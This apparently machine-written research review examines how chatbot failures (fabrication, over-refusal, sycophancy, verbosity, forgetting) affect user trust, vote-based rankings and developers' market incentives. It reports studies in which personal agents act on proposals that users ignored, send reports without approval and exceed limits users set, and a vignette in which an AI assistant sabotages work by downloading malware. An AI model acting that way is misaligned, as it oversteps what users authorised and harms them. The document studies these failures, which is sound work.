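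People were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after the bare sentence. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person would give a random right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. Kim and colleagues similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was true.

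A few words that accurately conveyed the model's confidence worked better. The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded, then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Catching errors in long answers

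Greater confidence could do harm if it stops people from catching mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 problems adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. Each problem came with a GPT-5 response of 42 to 150 words, containing a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven responses, the researchers left the reasoning unchanged but planted an error in the conclusion. Participants had to say whether each response was correct.

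| Length of response | Participants judged correctly when the model was right (95% interval) | Participants judged correctly when the model was wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% (53–85%) | 24.5% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81.1% (72–88%) | 54.2% (36–71%) |
| Long | 79.5% (54–93%) | 30.7% (17–49%) |

When the model was wrong, participants did worse than chance (50%) with short and long responses, and about as well as chance with medium ones.

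The apparent advantage of medium length is much less certain than the overall effect of the model's errors. Only seven responses were wrong, and these were split among three lengths, so one or two unusually easy problems could have produced the advantage. The researchers also didn't write each response at several lengths, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the problem.

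Even the long responses were short compared with those in ordinary use, so the experiment didn't test how well people check an answer several pages long. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to find, because each conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it, a clue readers wouldn't have if the error were in the middle of a long argument. One participant noticed "a switch at the end".

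### Why long answers win votes

A ranking built from users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, has a length bias if voters tend to choose the longer of two answers just because it is longer. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared ten models, and the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes.

That figure overstates the effect of length, because longer answers may come from better models and often contain more formatting. When the researchers estimated the effects of length and formatting together, length had a smaller weight (0.17) than lists (0.29) or bold text (0.22).

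People don't always favour longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators chose the longer role-playing reply in only 51% of comparisons. This may be partly because the replies tended to be short, which left less room for padding. But the annotators also had to follow detailed criteria and justify every choice, which people voting for answers on public websites usually don't have to do.

Developers often use AI models instead of people to judge answers, and some of these models also favor padding. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one had been expanded to nearly three times the length of the other. An unbiased judge should have called a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose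 the shorter answer slightly more often. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A model can therefore reward completeness without rewarding padding, and developers can test for this before relying on it as a judge.

### Taking length out of a ranking

Many voting websites rank chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. To correct for length, the ranking's operators add the difference in length to the regression as another variable. In words, the logarithm of the odds that answer A beats answer B equals the strength of A's model, minus the strength of B's model, plus a weight for length multiplied by how much longer A's answer is. In symbols:

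ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b + g × d

Here p is the probability that A wins, a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in answer length, measured in standard deviations, and g is the weight for length. The regression estimates g from all the votes together. Since each model has its own strength score, g depends largely on how each model does when its answers are longer or shorter than usual.

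Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The odds of A winning are 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. If g is 0.2, length contributes 0.2 to that figure and the difference in strength contributes the other 0.21. With answers of equal length, A would win 55% of votes, so length was responsible for about half of its lead.

In one ranking by AI judges, a model could change its score by writing more or less. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a regression to correct for length, which reduced a measure of this weakness from 26% to 10%. A few months later LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, adapted the method to its own ranking and also corrected for headers, bold text and lists.

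Ranking operators now correct for more than length and layout. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes also correcting for emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for an answer's loading time. Compar:IA, a voting website run by the French government, applies its correction by default. In July 2026, this correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026).

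Zilinskas and colleagues also analysed about 127,000 French votes on 116 models. After accounting for formatting and features of the language, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% better odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 52% to 48%. The link was much stronger among answers of below-median length (44.6%) than among longer ones (6.3%). This may be because extra words often complete a short answer but add little to a long one.

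If so, correcting for length may remove some real quality from the ranking along with the bias. To check whether the correction helped, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of model capability that doesn't depend on votes. For the 38 models they could match, the correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and 0.635 after correcting for length and language as well. The first drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that correction made the ranking a better guide to capability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected rankings. Separating bias from quality would take an experiment that changed the presentation of an answer but not its content.

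A ranking corrected for length gives developers less reason to pad their answers. But this pressure to be concise comes from the people who run the ranking, so a developer that relies on uncorrected votes from its own users may still conclude that longer answers are better.

### Users notice when a chatbot forgets

Companion apps, which let people talk to an invented friend or partner, depend heavily on memory. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular ones: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. It found misleading claims about the characters' abilities, including "infinite" memory. In Paradot, a user who clicked to see the memories the app said it was creating got an offer to upgrade instead.

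Rauh and colleagues also searched nearly 14,000 Google Play reviews of the five apps. Users complained about having to repeat things they had already told the characters. A Linky user wrote that the app "has limited memory causing me to remind it constantly", and a HiWaifu user wrote that "It forgets my whole persona's details". Rauh and colleagues interpret such complaints as frustration with a disrupted relationship as well as a broken product. They selected reviews that resembled descriptions of particular problems, so their counts don't show what share of users complain about memory.

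Developers can get reviews soon after they change a product. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the app version in use when each was posted. Average ratings rose and fell from version to version, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Recurring complaints in the 53,927 one- and two-star reviews included memory and context problems, content filters, login failures, advertisements and a perceived decline in the quality of replies. Many reviewers compared the app with how it used to be, in phrases such as "bring back old c.ai".

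The study doesn't show that worse memory caused any particular fall in ratings. A new version may change many things at once, and a company can change the underlying model without releasing a new version of the app. Munira and Manikonda counted a change of more than 0.3 stars as a shock, but the average change between versions was about 0.3, so some of these shocks may have been ordinary variation.

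Memory was also a main theme in the milder negative reviews, which often contained phrases such as "used to love this" and "please fix". It was not a main theme in the more hostile reviews, where censorship came up instead. People who complain about forgetting may therefore still want to keep using the app. Their complaints also help developers by identifying the fault, which a low rating alone does not.

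### When remembering is unwelcome

Users don't simply want chatbots to remember more. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, and drew their main findings from eight of them. Participants liked it when a companion picked up a shared story or asked about something they had been making. One was frustrated at having to resupply instructions and materials during an image-generation task.

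But they also objected when companions brought up accurate memories at the wrong moment. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another user asked for an iced drink, and her companion reminded her that she used to prefer avoiding cold ones. She said, "He cannot tell which memories fit which moment". Participants also complained that chatbots assumed they still had a cold from weeks earlier, or inferred a fixed personality from a few remarks.

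One participant wanted the chatbot to ask before using what it remembered, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete the stored information. The first reported bad experiences with memory "every three or four days" but still used chatbots often. The interviews covered so few people, most of them devoted users, that they can't show how common these preferences are or how often users leave when they aren't met.

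A developer that suppresses unwanted memories may also make its model forgetful again. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions telling models to check whether a memory was still valid, permitted and useful before mentioning it. In one test, a user who was sleeping badly referred to "that thing", and the stored history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. A model without the full instructions named both and asked which one the user meant. The model with the full instructions said it couldn't guess. Two AI judges preferred the first reply. Across 400 comparisons, the judges favoured the new instructions overall, but no users rated the replies.

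### False memory

A chatbot can also remember something that never happened. One interview participant had to correct a romantic past that the chatbot had invented for a fictional character, and could do so because the chatbot mentioned it. A false memory is harder to notice if it stays in storage until the system acts on it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in personal agents, which can send messages, make purchases and change schedules for their users. In one test, the assistant suggested always choosing audiobooks read by their authors over versions read by celebrities. The user didn't respond to this and asked when their passport expired. The memory system still recorded that the user "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and that they had chosen one. When the user later asked for another audiobook, agents running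 on four different models all followed this supposed preference without checking.

The researchers built 160 such scenarios into long simulated conversations. In some versions the user accepted the assistant's proposal; in others the user ignored it and changed the subject. The same request came up later in both. An agent passed only if it acted without asking when the user had accepted the proposal and asked first when the user had ignored it, so agents that always acted or always asked would fail.

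Two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models, passed between 6% and 21% of these pairs. When the agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. With memory turned on, the share of ignored proposals that the agents carried out rose by 4 to 14 percentage points.

A poor record explains only some of these failures. In another test, the assistant offered to send market reports to clients without approval, and the user asked about a basketball game instead of answering. When the user later mentioned that a report was drafted, agents with access to the entire conversation sent it to the client anyway. Agents also ignored limits users had set. After a user agreed to video for calls "with Leah only", three of four agents also arranged a video call with the user's editor.

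The conversations and actions were simulated, so these figures don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. But the opportunity to make them is common. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals. Users may not bother to reject a suggestion because they don't expect silence to count as consent.

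### What the market is likely to fix

Users' complaints push developers to reduce forgetting, and some of that work should make chatbots safer. If a baker mentions a customer's nut allergy, a chatbot that remembers it is less likely to suggest an almond cake. But the lapses users report are likely to be less dangerous than the ones they miss. The baker will notice that the chatbot has forgotten the allergy only if she remembers it herself, and then she can repeat it before anyone is harmed. If she has forgotten too, she may bake the cake and give the chatbot a good rating.

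Developers may also respond to complaints by storing more, especially since users can be reluctant to leave a chatbot that remembers them. But storing more can make false memory worse. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a memory system called Mem0 led an agent to carry out 26% of the assistant's proposals that the user had ignored. When the researchers added the text of the proposals to the system's memory, the figure rose to 53%. It fell to 29% when they also noted whether the user had accepted each proposal.

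Standard memory tests can miss this. Another system, MemOS, scored 75% on a test of keeping facts about users up to date but, with the same model, passed only 11% of the pairs testing whether the agent could tell an accepted proposal from an ignored one. A developer that chose its memory system by the first test could satisfy users who hate repeating themselves and still sell an agent that acts without their permission.

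Chen and colleagues had some success with a separate record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applied. The agent had to check this record before taking any consequential action. With one memory system, this reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% on one model and from 44% to 8% on another. Letting users inspect the memory would also help, but they might overlook an entry about audiobooks that sounded like something they could have said.

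Verbosity is a different problem for safety, because padding is rarely dangerous in itself. A user who asks how many grams are in an ounce and gets six paragraphs on the history of weights loses only a little time. But a long explanation of a wrong medical dose could make the user more confident in it and less likely to check it. Users' irritation pushes developers to cut obvious padding, as in the answer about ounces. It gives them much less incentive to fix the answer about the dose, because a user who finds the explanation convincing won't complain.

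## Which failures cost the most trust: complaints, ratings and choices compared

The five failures rank differently in complaints, ratings and choices. Users complain most about chatbots' fabrications, but when they rate individual answers, they score refusals lower than fabrications. When they choose a chatbot to keep talking to, many pick the one that flatters them. Developers may therefore fix different failures depending on which measure they watch.

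### What users complain about

The largest collection of complaints is in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked them, among other things, whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they wanted or valued. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, while 11.7% thought AI was too restricted and 10.8% worried about sycophancy.

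These shares overlap because one answer could count towards several concerns, and respondents raised 2.3 on average. Claude sorted the answers into broad categories. Unreliability, for example, covers fabrication, other inaccuracies and the work of checking answers. Verbosity and forgetting don't appear among the published concerns. All the respondents were Claude users who had found the product worth keeping, so the interviews would have missed people who left because of a failure.

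A less common concern may do more damage to people's view of AI than the most common one. Concern about jobs and the economy, which 22.3% raised, predicted people's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern, including unreliability. Nearly half of the lawyers described running into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say AI had helped them make better decisions.

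A much smaller survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), covers all five failures. It collected 388 responses in late 2025 through professional networks and technology forums, mainly on Reddit. When 170 people described the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, 22.4% of the answers concerned fabrication and 15.3% censorship, which included over-refusals. Forgetting accounted for 10.0%, verbosity for 7.6% and sycophancy for 2.9%. Only 4.7% were about poor reasoning, such as mistakes in arithmetic or logic.

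These percentages come from few people, so the gaps between fabrication (38 complaints) and censorship (26), and between forgetting (17) and verbosity (13), could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy, with five complaints, is more clearly behind. The researchers coded the answers without formally checking whether independent coders would agree, and they call the counts rough indicators. The sample was whoever saw the survey and chose to answer, and about 80% of those who gave details used chatbots daily.

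Fabrication no longer led forgetting when people in this survey were asked what they most wanted their preferred chatbot to have or do better. In response, 11.9% named long-term memory and 8.8% named better accuracy, a gap too small to show that people care more about memory.

Complaints on Reddit also concentrate on reliability. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the problems people reported with seven chatbots, and 58% fell under validity and reliability. That category includes inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests as well as fabrication. Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report problems they notice immediately in daily use.

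Li and colleagues also split complaints about sycophancy across categories. One user said that Gemini would eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if the user insisted. They counted this as a security problem, because the user had manipulated the chatbot. They put another user's complaint, that ChatGPT helps people justify bad behaviour, under safety. The category totals therefore don't identify either complaint as sycophancy.

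These totals don't show how much a single failure bothers people, because they also depend on how often each failure happens. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, fabrication drew nearly eight times as many complaints as sycophancy, but the survey didn't measure how often either occurred. If chatbots fabricated eight times as often as they flattered, the two would be about equally annoying per instance. But a fabrication would draw about 76 times as many complaints as an instance of flattery if flattery were ten times as common.

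### What the stars show

App reviews include a star rating with the written comment. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025) used a language model to sort 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps by topic. Reviews about content policy and censorship averaged 2.4 stars out of five. Those about AI performance, which includes accuracy, speed and memory, averaged 4.2.

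In a sample the researchers read themselves, 55% of the reviews about content policy expressed dissatisfaction and 28% were positive. Complaints that filters blocked harmless requests (29%) were much more common than complaints that they let inappropriate material through (6%).

The star averages don't show that refusals damage trust more than fabrications do. People tend to mention content policy when a filter has got in their way, whereas 80% of the reviews about performance were positive. About 18% of the performance reviews reported limitations such as poor memory or wrong answers, but the 4.2 average combines these with the praise.

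The gap also depends on who writes the reviews. For the 59 apps available in both stores, AlMulla and colleagues found that reviews about performance averaged 4.2 stars on Google Play and 3.3 on Apple's App Store. Reviews about content policy averaged about 2.5 and 2.4, so they were about 1.7 stars lower than performance reviews on Google Play and about 0.9 lower on the App Store.

Reviews that report hallucinations score even lower. They averaged 1.8 stars in *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025), compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features but reported no hallucination. Some of that gap came from the method, because the program that selected the reviews favoured those with few stars and negative language. The researchers also defined hallucination broadly. False facts and invented details made up only 53% of the reports, and the rest included nonsense,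 malformed images and endless repetition.

The 1.8 therefore can't be compared directly with the 2.4 for content policy. In the study by AlMulla and colleagues, two of the lowest averages were for problems unrelated to the five failures. Technical difficulties averaged 2.1 stars, and the way apps charge money averaged 2.2. A developer that cared only about its star ratings might fix crashes and billing first.

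### Four measures side by side

The table below combines the complaints that Awan and colleagues collected with results from experiments, votes and usage logs. Nahar and colleagues compared ratings of fabrications and refusals, and asked people about the system as a whole. Zheng and colleagues measured intention to return after a single refusal, and Kireyev analysed the usage logs. Cheng and colleagues measured ratings and return intentions for sycophancy, and Ibrahim and colleagues studied the choice between three chatbots. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed the votes on longer answers, and Anthis and colleagues ran the bidding experiment. "Untested" means that no study found so far isolates the effect.

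| Failure | Stated complaints | Rating of the single answer | Intention to return | Willingness to pay or switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 22.4% | Below a right answer, but about 1.6 points above a refusal on a five-point scale | Untested on its own | Untested; people bid less for a diagram tool that made more visible errors |
| Refusal | 15.3% | Lowest of the three replies compared | Lower after one refusal; no clear change for a system that sometimes refused | Some users abandoned the conversation; payment and switching untested |
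| Sycophancy | 2.9% | 9% higher than for a disapproving chatbot | 13% higher than for a disapproving chatbot | 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot out of three; payment untested |
| Verbosity | 7.6% | Longer answers tend to win more votes | Untested | Untested |
| Forgetting | 10.0% | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The row for forgetting has the fewest entries, although forgetting was the third most common complaint. It may be harder to study than refusals, because a researcher can create a refusal with one sentence but needs a longer conversation before a chatbot can forget anything. Reviews of companion apps show that forgetting annoys people, but they can't show how much forgetting alone lowers a rating.

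### Why refusal and fabrication change places

People can complain only about fabrications they know of, but people in rating experiments usually don't know which answers are false. A fabrication can therefore get a tolerable rating at first and a bitter complaint after the user has checked it.

The two measures also cover different refusals. The complaints about censorship are mostly about policy refusals, such as a chatbot declining to write a violent scene. The refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested were admissions of ignorance. Awan and colleagues treat fabrication and censorship as a trade-off, in which reducing one tends to increase the other. That is plausible for admissions of ignorance, because a model that guesses less will leave more questions unanswered. It is less convincing for policy refusals, because a developer could allow violent fiction without making its model invent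 more legal citations.

Angry complaints may also understate the loss of trust, because some people may believe the chatbot less without leaving an angry review. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust, but only 9% expressed an emotional reaction such as frustration or concern.

### Why people object to flattery and return to it

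Sycophancy came up about 40% as often as unreliability in Anthropic's interviews, but only 13% as often as fabrication in the survey by Awan and colleagues. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. Someone asked about their values may object to AI that tells people what they want to hear, even though it is unlikely to be what frustrates them most.

The samples may also explain some of it. The five complaints about sycophancy in the survey were about Claude, and everyone in the interviews used Claude. With so few complaints, though, this could be a coincidence.

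People who return to a flattering chatbot are judging the conversation they just had, not chatbots in general. They may see the problem only later. One person in Anthropic's interviews said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family, and concluded, "Claude should have been more critical of me." That person might well have rated those conversations highly at the time.

Naveed and Fain found a similar conflict between how much people value truthfulness and which chatbots they approve of. Developers can collect data on approval more easily, because users show it in every conversation.

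### How much of the difference is real

The people who complained about fabrication and the people who rated it above refusal took part in different studies and used AI for different tasks, which could explain part of the reversal. In Anthropic's interviews, people in law, finance, government and health care mentioned unreliability at nearly twice the average rate. In the app reviews, many complaints about censorship came from people who wanted mature or violent stories. Lawyers and role-players could rank the failures in opposite orders even if both groups answered the same question.

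The measure can change the result even when the people stay the same. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people gave lower ratings to individual refusals but not to the system that gave them. Better sampling would not remove this difference, because rating a response and rating a system measure different things.

### What users do when they have alternatives

Many users can turn to another chatbot after a failure without cancelling anything, because they already use more than one. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete data, 82.4% used at least two chatbots and 52.9% used at least three. Using several is probably less common among the general public than among people who answer surveys on technology forums.

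The survey recorded who had switched their main chatbot, but not which failure, if any, had made them leave. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude, 11 came from ChatGPT. This may be weak evidence about ChatGPT's faults, since ChatGPT was the first chatbot for 72% of its users, and many people may have switched from it simply because they had started there.

Grok offers the closest link between a failure and users' choice of chatbot. The 26 Grok users gave content policy an average importance of 3.69 out of five, higher than any other reason for using it, so refusals by other chatbots may have brought Grok some customers. Grok's average satisfaction score was 3.50, compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT, but with so few users this difference could be due to chance.

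Awan and colleagues also asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would choose a cheaper one, 20.3% would move to a rival chatbot, and 14.5% would give up AI altogether. People may overstate how readily they would leave, but the question is about one specific change. Researchers could ask an equivalent question about failures, such as what people would do if their chatbot fabricated information 25% more often or forgot 25% more of what they told it.

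### The missing experiment

No study found so far compares all five failures in one experiment. Ashktorab and colleagues came closest by asking the same people about three kinds of error. They left out flattery, which users often miss, because they were studying apologies and wanted errors that a user could plausibly detect and the chatbot could repair.

A better comparison would give each person one of six versions of the same chatbot to use for a month. One version would work as well as possible, and each of the others would have one of the five failures in a tenth of its replies. Because the failures would be equally frequent, researchers could compare how much each one reduces trust.

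The failures would also have to do similar damage. Suppose a user earns $0.50 for each task completed correctly and on time. A fabricated answer, a needless refusal, praise for a plan with a fatal flaw, a forgotten budget limit or an answer buried in six paragraphs could each cost the user that $0.50. If people then reacted more strongly to needless refusals than to fabrications, the size of the loss would be a less likely explanation. Correct refusals would need a separate test, because a chatbot that admits ignorance may save the user money.

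After each session, researchers would tell half the people using each version which replies had failed. This would separate failures that people forgive from failures they don't notice. The study would have 12 groups and would need about 400 people in each, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

Participants would rate individual replies during the month, then report how much they trusted the chatbot and whether they would return. They would also bid real money for another month of access, using the same method as Anthis and colleagues. Afterwards, researchers would record how much participants used the chatbot when a rival was just as easy to open. If the researchers also recorded complaints, all four columns of the table would describe the same people.

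The results could show which remedy is likely to work. If fabrication lowered bids only among people who learned about it, exposing errors more effectively would strengthen developers' incentive to prevent them. If people kept bidding high for the sycophantic version after learning how its praise had harmed them, exposing the flattery would not be enough to give developers an incentive to reduce it.

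Such an experiment could safely include only small losses. Someone who loses $0.50 to a fabricated answer may forgive it, but would probably react differently to a wrong dose of medicine. Participants would also bear every loss themselves, so their bids wouldn't measure how much they would pay to prevent harm to someone else.

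## Does a failure cost the responsible developer money?

Losing trust can cost a developer money when users leave, business customers pay less for its model, or a court awards damages. Any of these losses can be small or fall on a company that didn't cause the failure, which leaves the developer little reason to fix it.

### Distrust and growing use

Americans have taken up chatbots quickly without coming to trust the companies that make them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of adults have little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over the same period, the share who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. Pew changed the wording of its question about chatbot use between surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the share who had used ChatGPT, measured with the same wording each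 time, also rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

The people who distrust the companies and the people who use chatbots could be mostly different. If every non-user lacked confidence in the companies, only 8% of adults would be users who also lacked it. The true overlap is probably larger, because adults under 30 are the most likely both to use chatbots and to expect AI to harm society. Pew's question was about whether companies act responsibly, and a person can doubt that while believing a chatbot's answer about train times.

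Distrust does keep some people from using chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don't people use chatbots?* that 45% of non-users in the same survey gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. That is about 23% of all adults, a large group of possible customers. However, 60% also gave a lack of interest as a major reason, so many might stay away from even a perfectly accurate chatbot. People who avoid all chatbots also don't penalize the developer of the least accurate one more than other developers.

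Use of a product can also keep growing after a well-known failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Pew found that 34% of adults had used ChatGPT in its 2025 survey, and 44% said they used it in February 2026. The episode may still have cost OpenAI money. Use might have grown faster without it, and someone who now opens ChatGPT half as often still counts as a user. Subscriptions, downloads and share prices are also hard to interpret, because new models, price changes and rivals' products affect them too. A developer could measure the loss by giving an update to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half cancelled.

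### How people switch

In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4% of respondents had several chatbots. Such users can respond to one chatbot's failures by using it less, without cancelling it. For *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues asked ten people aged 23 to 29, all regular users of at least two AI models, to keep a diary for four days, and then interviewed them. Each had a main model for most tasks and turned to others when needed.

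Some participants chose a model based on how serious an error would be for them. One used a fast, cheap version of Gemini for everyday questions, such as which pharmacy product to buy, but the most capable model available for work. For him, the time lost correcting a weaker model's mistakes outweighed the savings on tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for heavy use. A developer whose model makes serious mistakes would lose this person's most valuable work first.

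Four participants used a second model to check the first. One pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini, asked it to find supporting evidence, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT and asked whether it was correct. This can catch fabrications that someone using only one chatbot would miss. But it also means that when a chatbot is unreliable, a rival gets extra use while the user continues to use the first one.

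Other participants stayed with one model even when they thought another might do better. Four said they sometimes did so because a new model wouldn't know their background. A wildlife photographer who had taught Gemini about his passion for birds said he could spend a whole day "taming Claude to understand my context", but found the idea too annoying. Suppose rebuilding this context would take eight hours and a better model would save him ten minutes a week. He would need 48 weeks to recover the time he spent switching.

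Stored memory therefore protects a developer from the consequences of its errors, especially with its longest-standing users. Pyo and colleagues suggest a portable "task card" that would carry a user's goals, constraints and earlier results from one model to another. That would make it easier for users to leave, but a developer with many settled users has little reason to offer it.

Three participants sometimes blamed themselves for poor results. One compared a person who complains after a careless request to "a bad driver claiming a Tesla is a bad car". Users who blame themselves rewrite the request instead of switching, which may be the right choice because a clearer question often gets a better answer. But if they also do this when the model is at fault, the developer loses no business over an error the user noticed.

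Participants often chose a model for reasons unrelated to its failures. One developed a lasting preference for Claude's writing because it seemed calm, while ChatGPT seemed to be showing off. Another followed experts' opinions on LinkedIn, and a third said he switched as soon as a new model scored higher on tests such as SWE-bench, which measures programming ability. People like the last two may respond to quality without detecting any errors themselves, but only to the kinds of quality that experts and tests measure. The study followed ten young participants through four days of diaries, so it can show some of the ways people switch but not how many customers a developer loses because of a failure.

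### When people blame AI in general

A user who blames all chatbots for one chatbot's error has no reason to switch to a rival. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalise in this way from one AI system to others. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures of AI in government. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

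People thought the second algorithm was more likely to fail than the second person. Longoni and colleagues call this effect algorithmic transference, and they also found it in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

| Failure that participants read about | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
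| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud checks (participants from technology) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the systems or people differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are much alike. The last two rows, which come from one experiment, support this. When participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people was no longer statistically significant. The gap also disappeared in another experiment, where a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. General dislike of algorithms can't easily explain these results, because it should have applied to the dissimilar algorithms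 too.

The belief affected what people said they would do. Parents who read about a faulty algorithm in Michigan, and whose own state used an algorithm, were less inclined to apply for family benefits from their state than parents who read about a faulty official and whose own state used an official. The first group averaged 3.97 and the second 2.93 on a scale where 7 meant they were unlikely to apply.

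Transference is probably weaker between chatbots with well-known names. The government algorithms had no brands, and participants knew nothing about the second one except its task. A person who has used both ChatGPT and Claude has better grounds for telling them apart. Generalising is sometimes reasonable, for example when two companies' products run on the same underlying model.

Deliberate misconduct by one AI also affects people's view of other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which each participant read about an assistant, described as either an AI or a human. The assistant either intentionally downloaded malicious software at work to create an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally.

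In the first experiment, participants judged chatbot assistants in general more harshly after one chatbot's sabotage, but a human assistant's sabotage had much the same effect on their judgment of human assistants. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs or all humans. When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage raised the immorality rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, while the same sabotage by a human Ezal had no significant effect on the rating of humans in general.

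Participants still judged the guilty AI more harshly than the rest. The sabotage raised Ezal's immorality rating by 2.79 points and that of AIs in general by 1.10, about 40% as much. Participants were judging a fictional assistant minutes after reading about it, and their moral judgements may not carry over to trust or purchases. But the story is closer than a made-up citation to the failures that worry safety researchers, and the result suggests that such a scandal would hurt careful developers too.

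Suppose 100 subscribers lose trust in a chatbot after a serious error. If they think a rival is more reliable, perhaps 80 will switch to it and 20 will stay. If they think all chatbots are equally unreliable, perhaps 20 will give up on chatbots and 80 will stay because they see no benefit in switching. The developer then loses 20 subscribers instead of 80. Its rivals gain none, and may lose some of their own.

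A shared penalty therefore means that a careless developer loses less money from its failures and a careful one earns less from its caution. It also gives developers a common interest in preventing each other's scandals, for instance by agreeing on safety standards. That may not be enough, because each developer would benefit from the others' caution whether or not it was cautious itself.

### What businesses pay for

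A business that builds a product on a developer's model may notice errors more reliably than consumers do, because its customers complain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out mathematically how much safety such businesses would buy when one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the fine, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

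The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost of serving a customer is:

c = a + b / n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of relevant safety training data, b is the extra cost of accidents when there is almost no such data, and β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents. Suppose a is 50 cents per enquiry, b is 10 cents and β is 0.5, so b is divided by the square root of n.

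| Training examples (n) | Avoidable cost of accidents per enquiry | Total cost per enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 cent | 51 cents |
| 400 | 0.5 cents | 50.5 cents |
| 1,600 | 0.25 cents | 50.25 cents |

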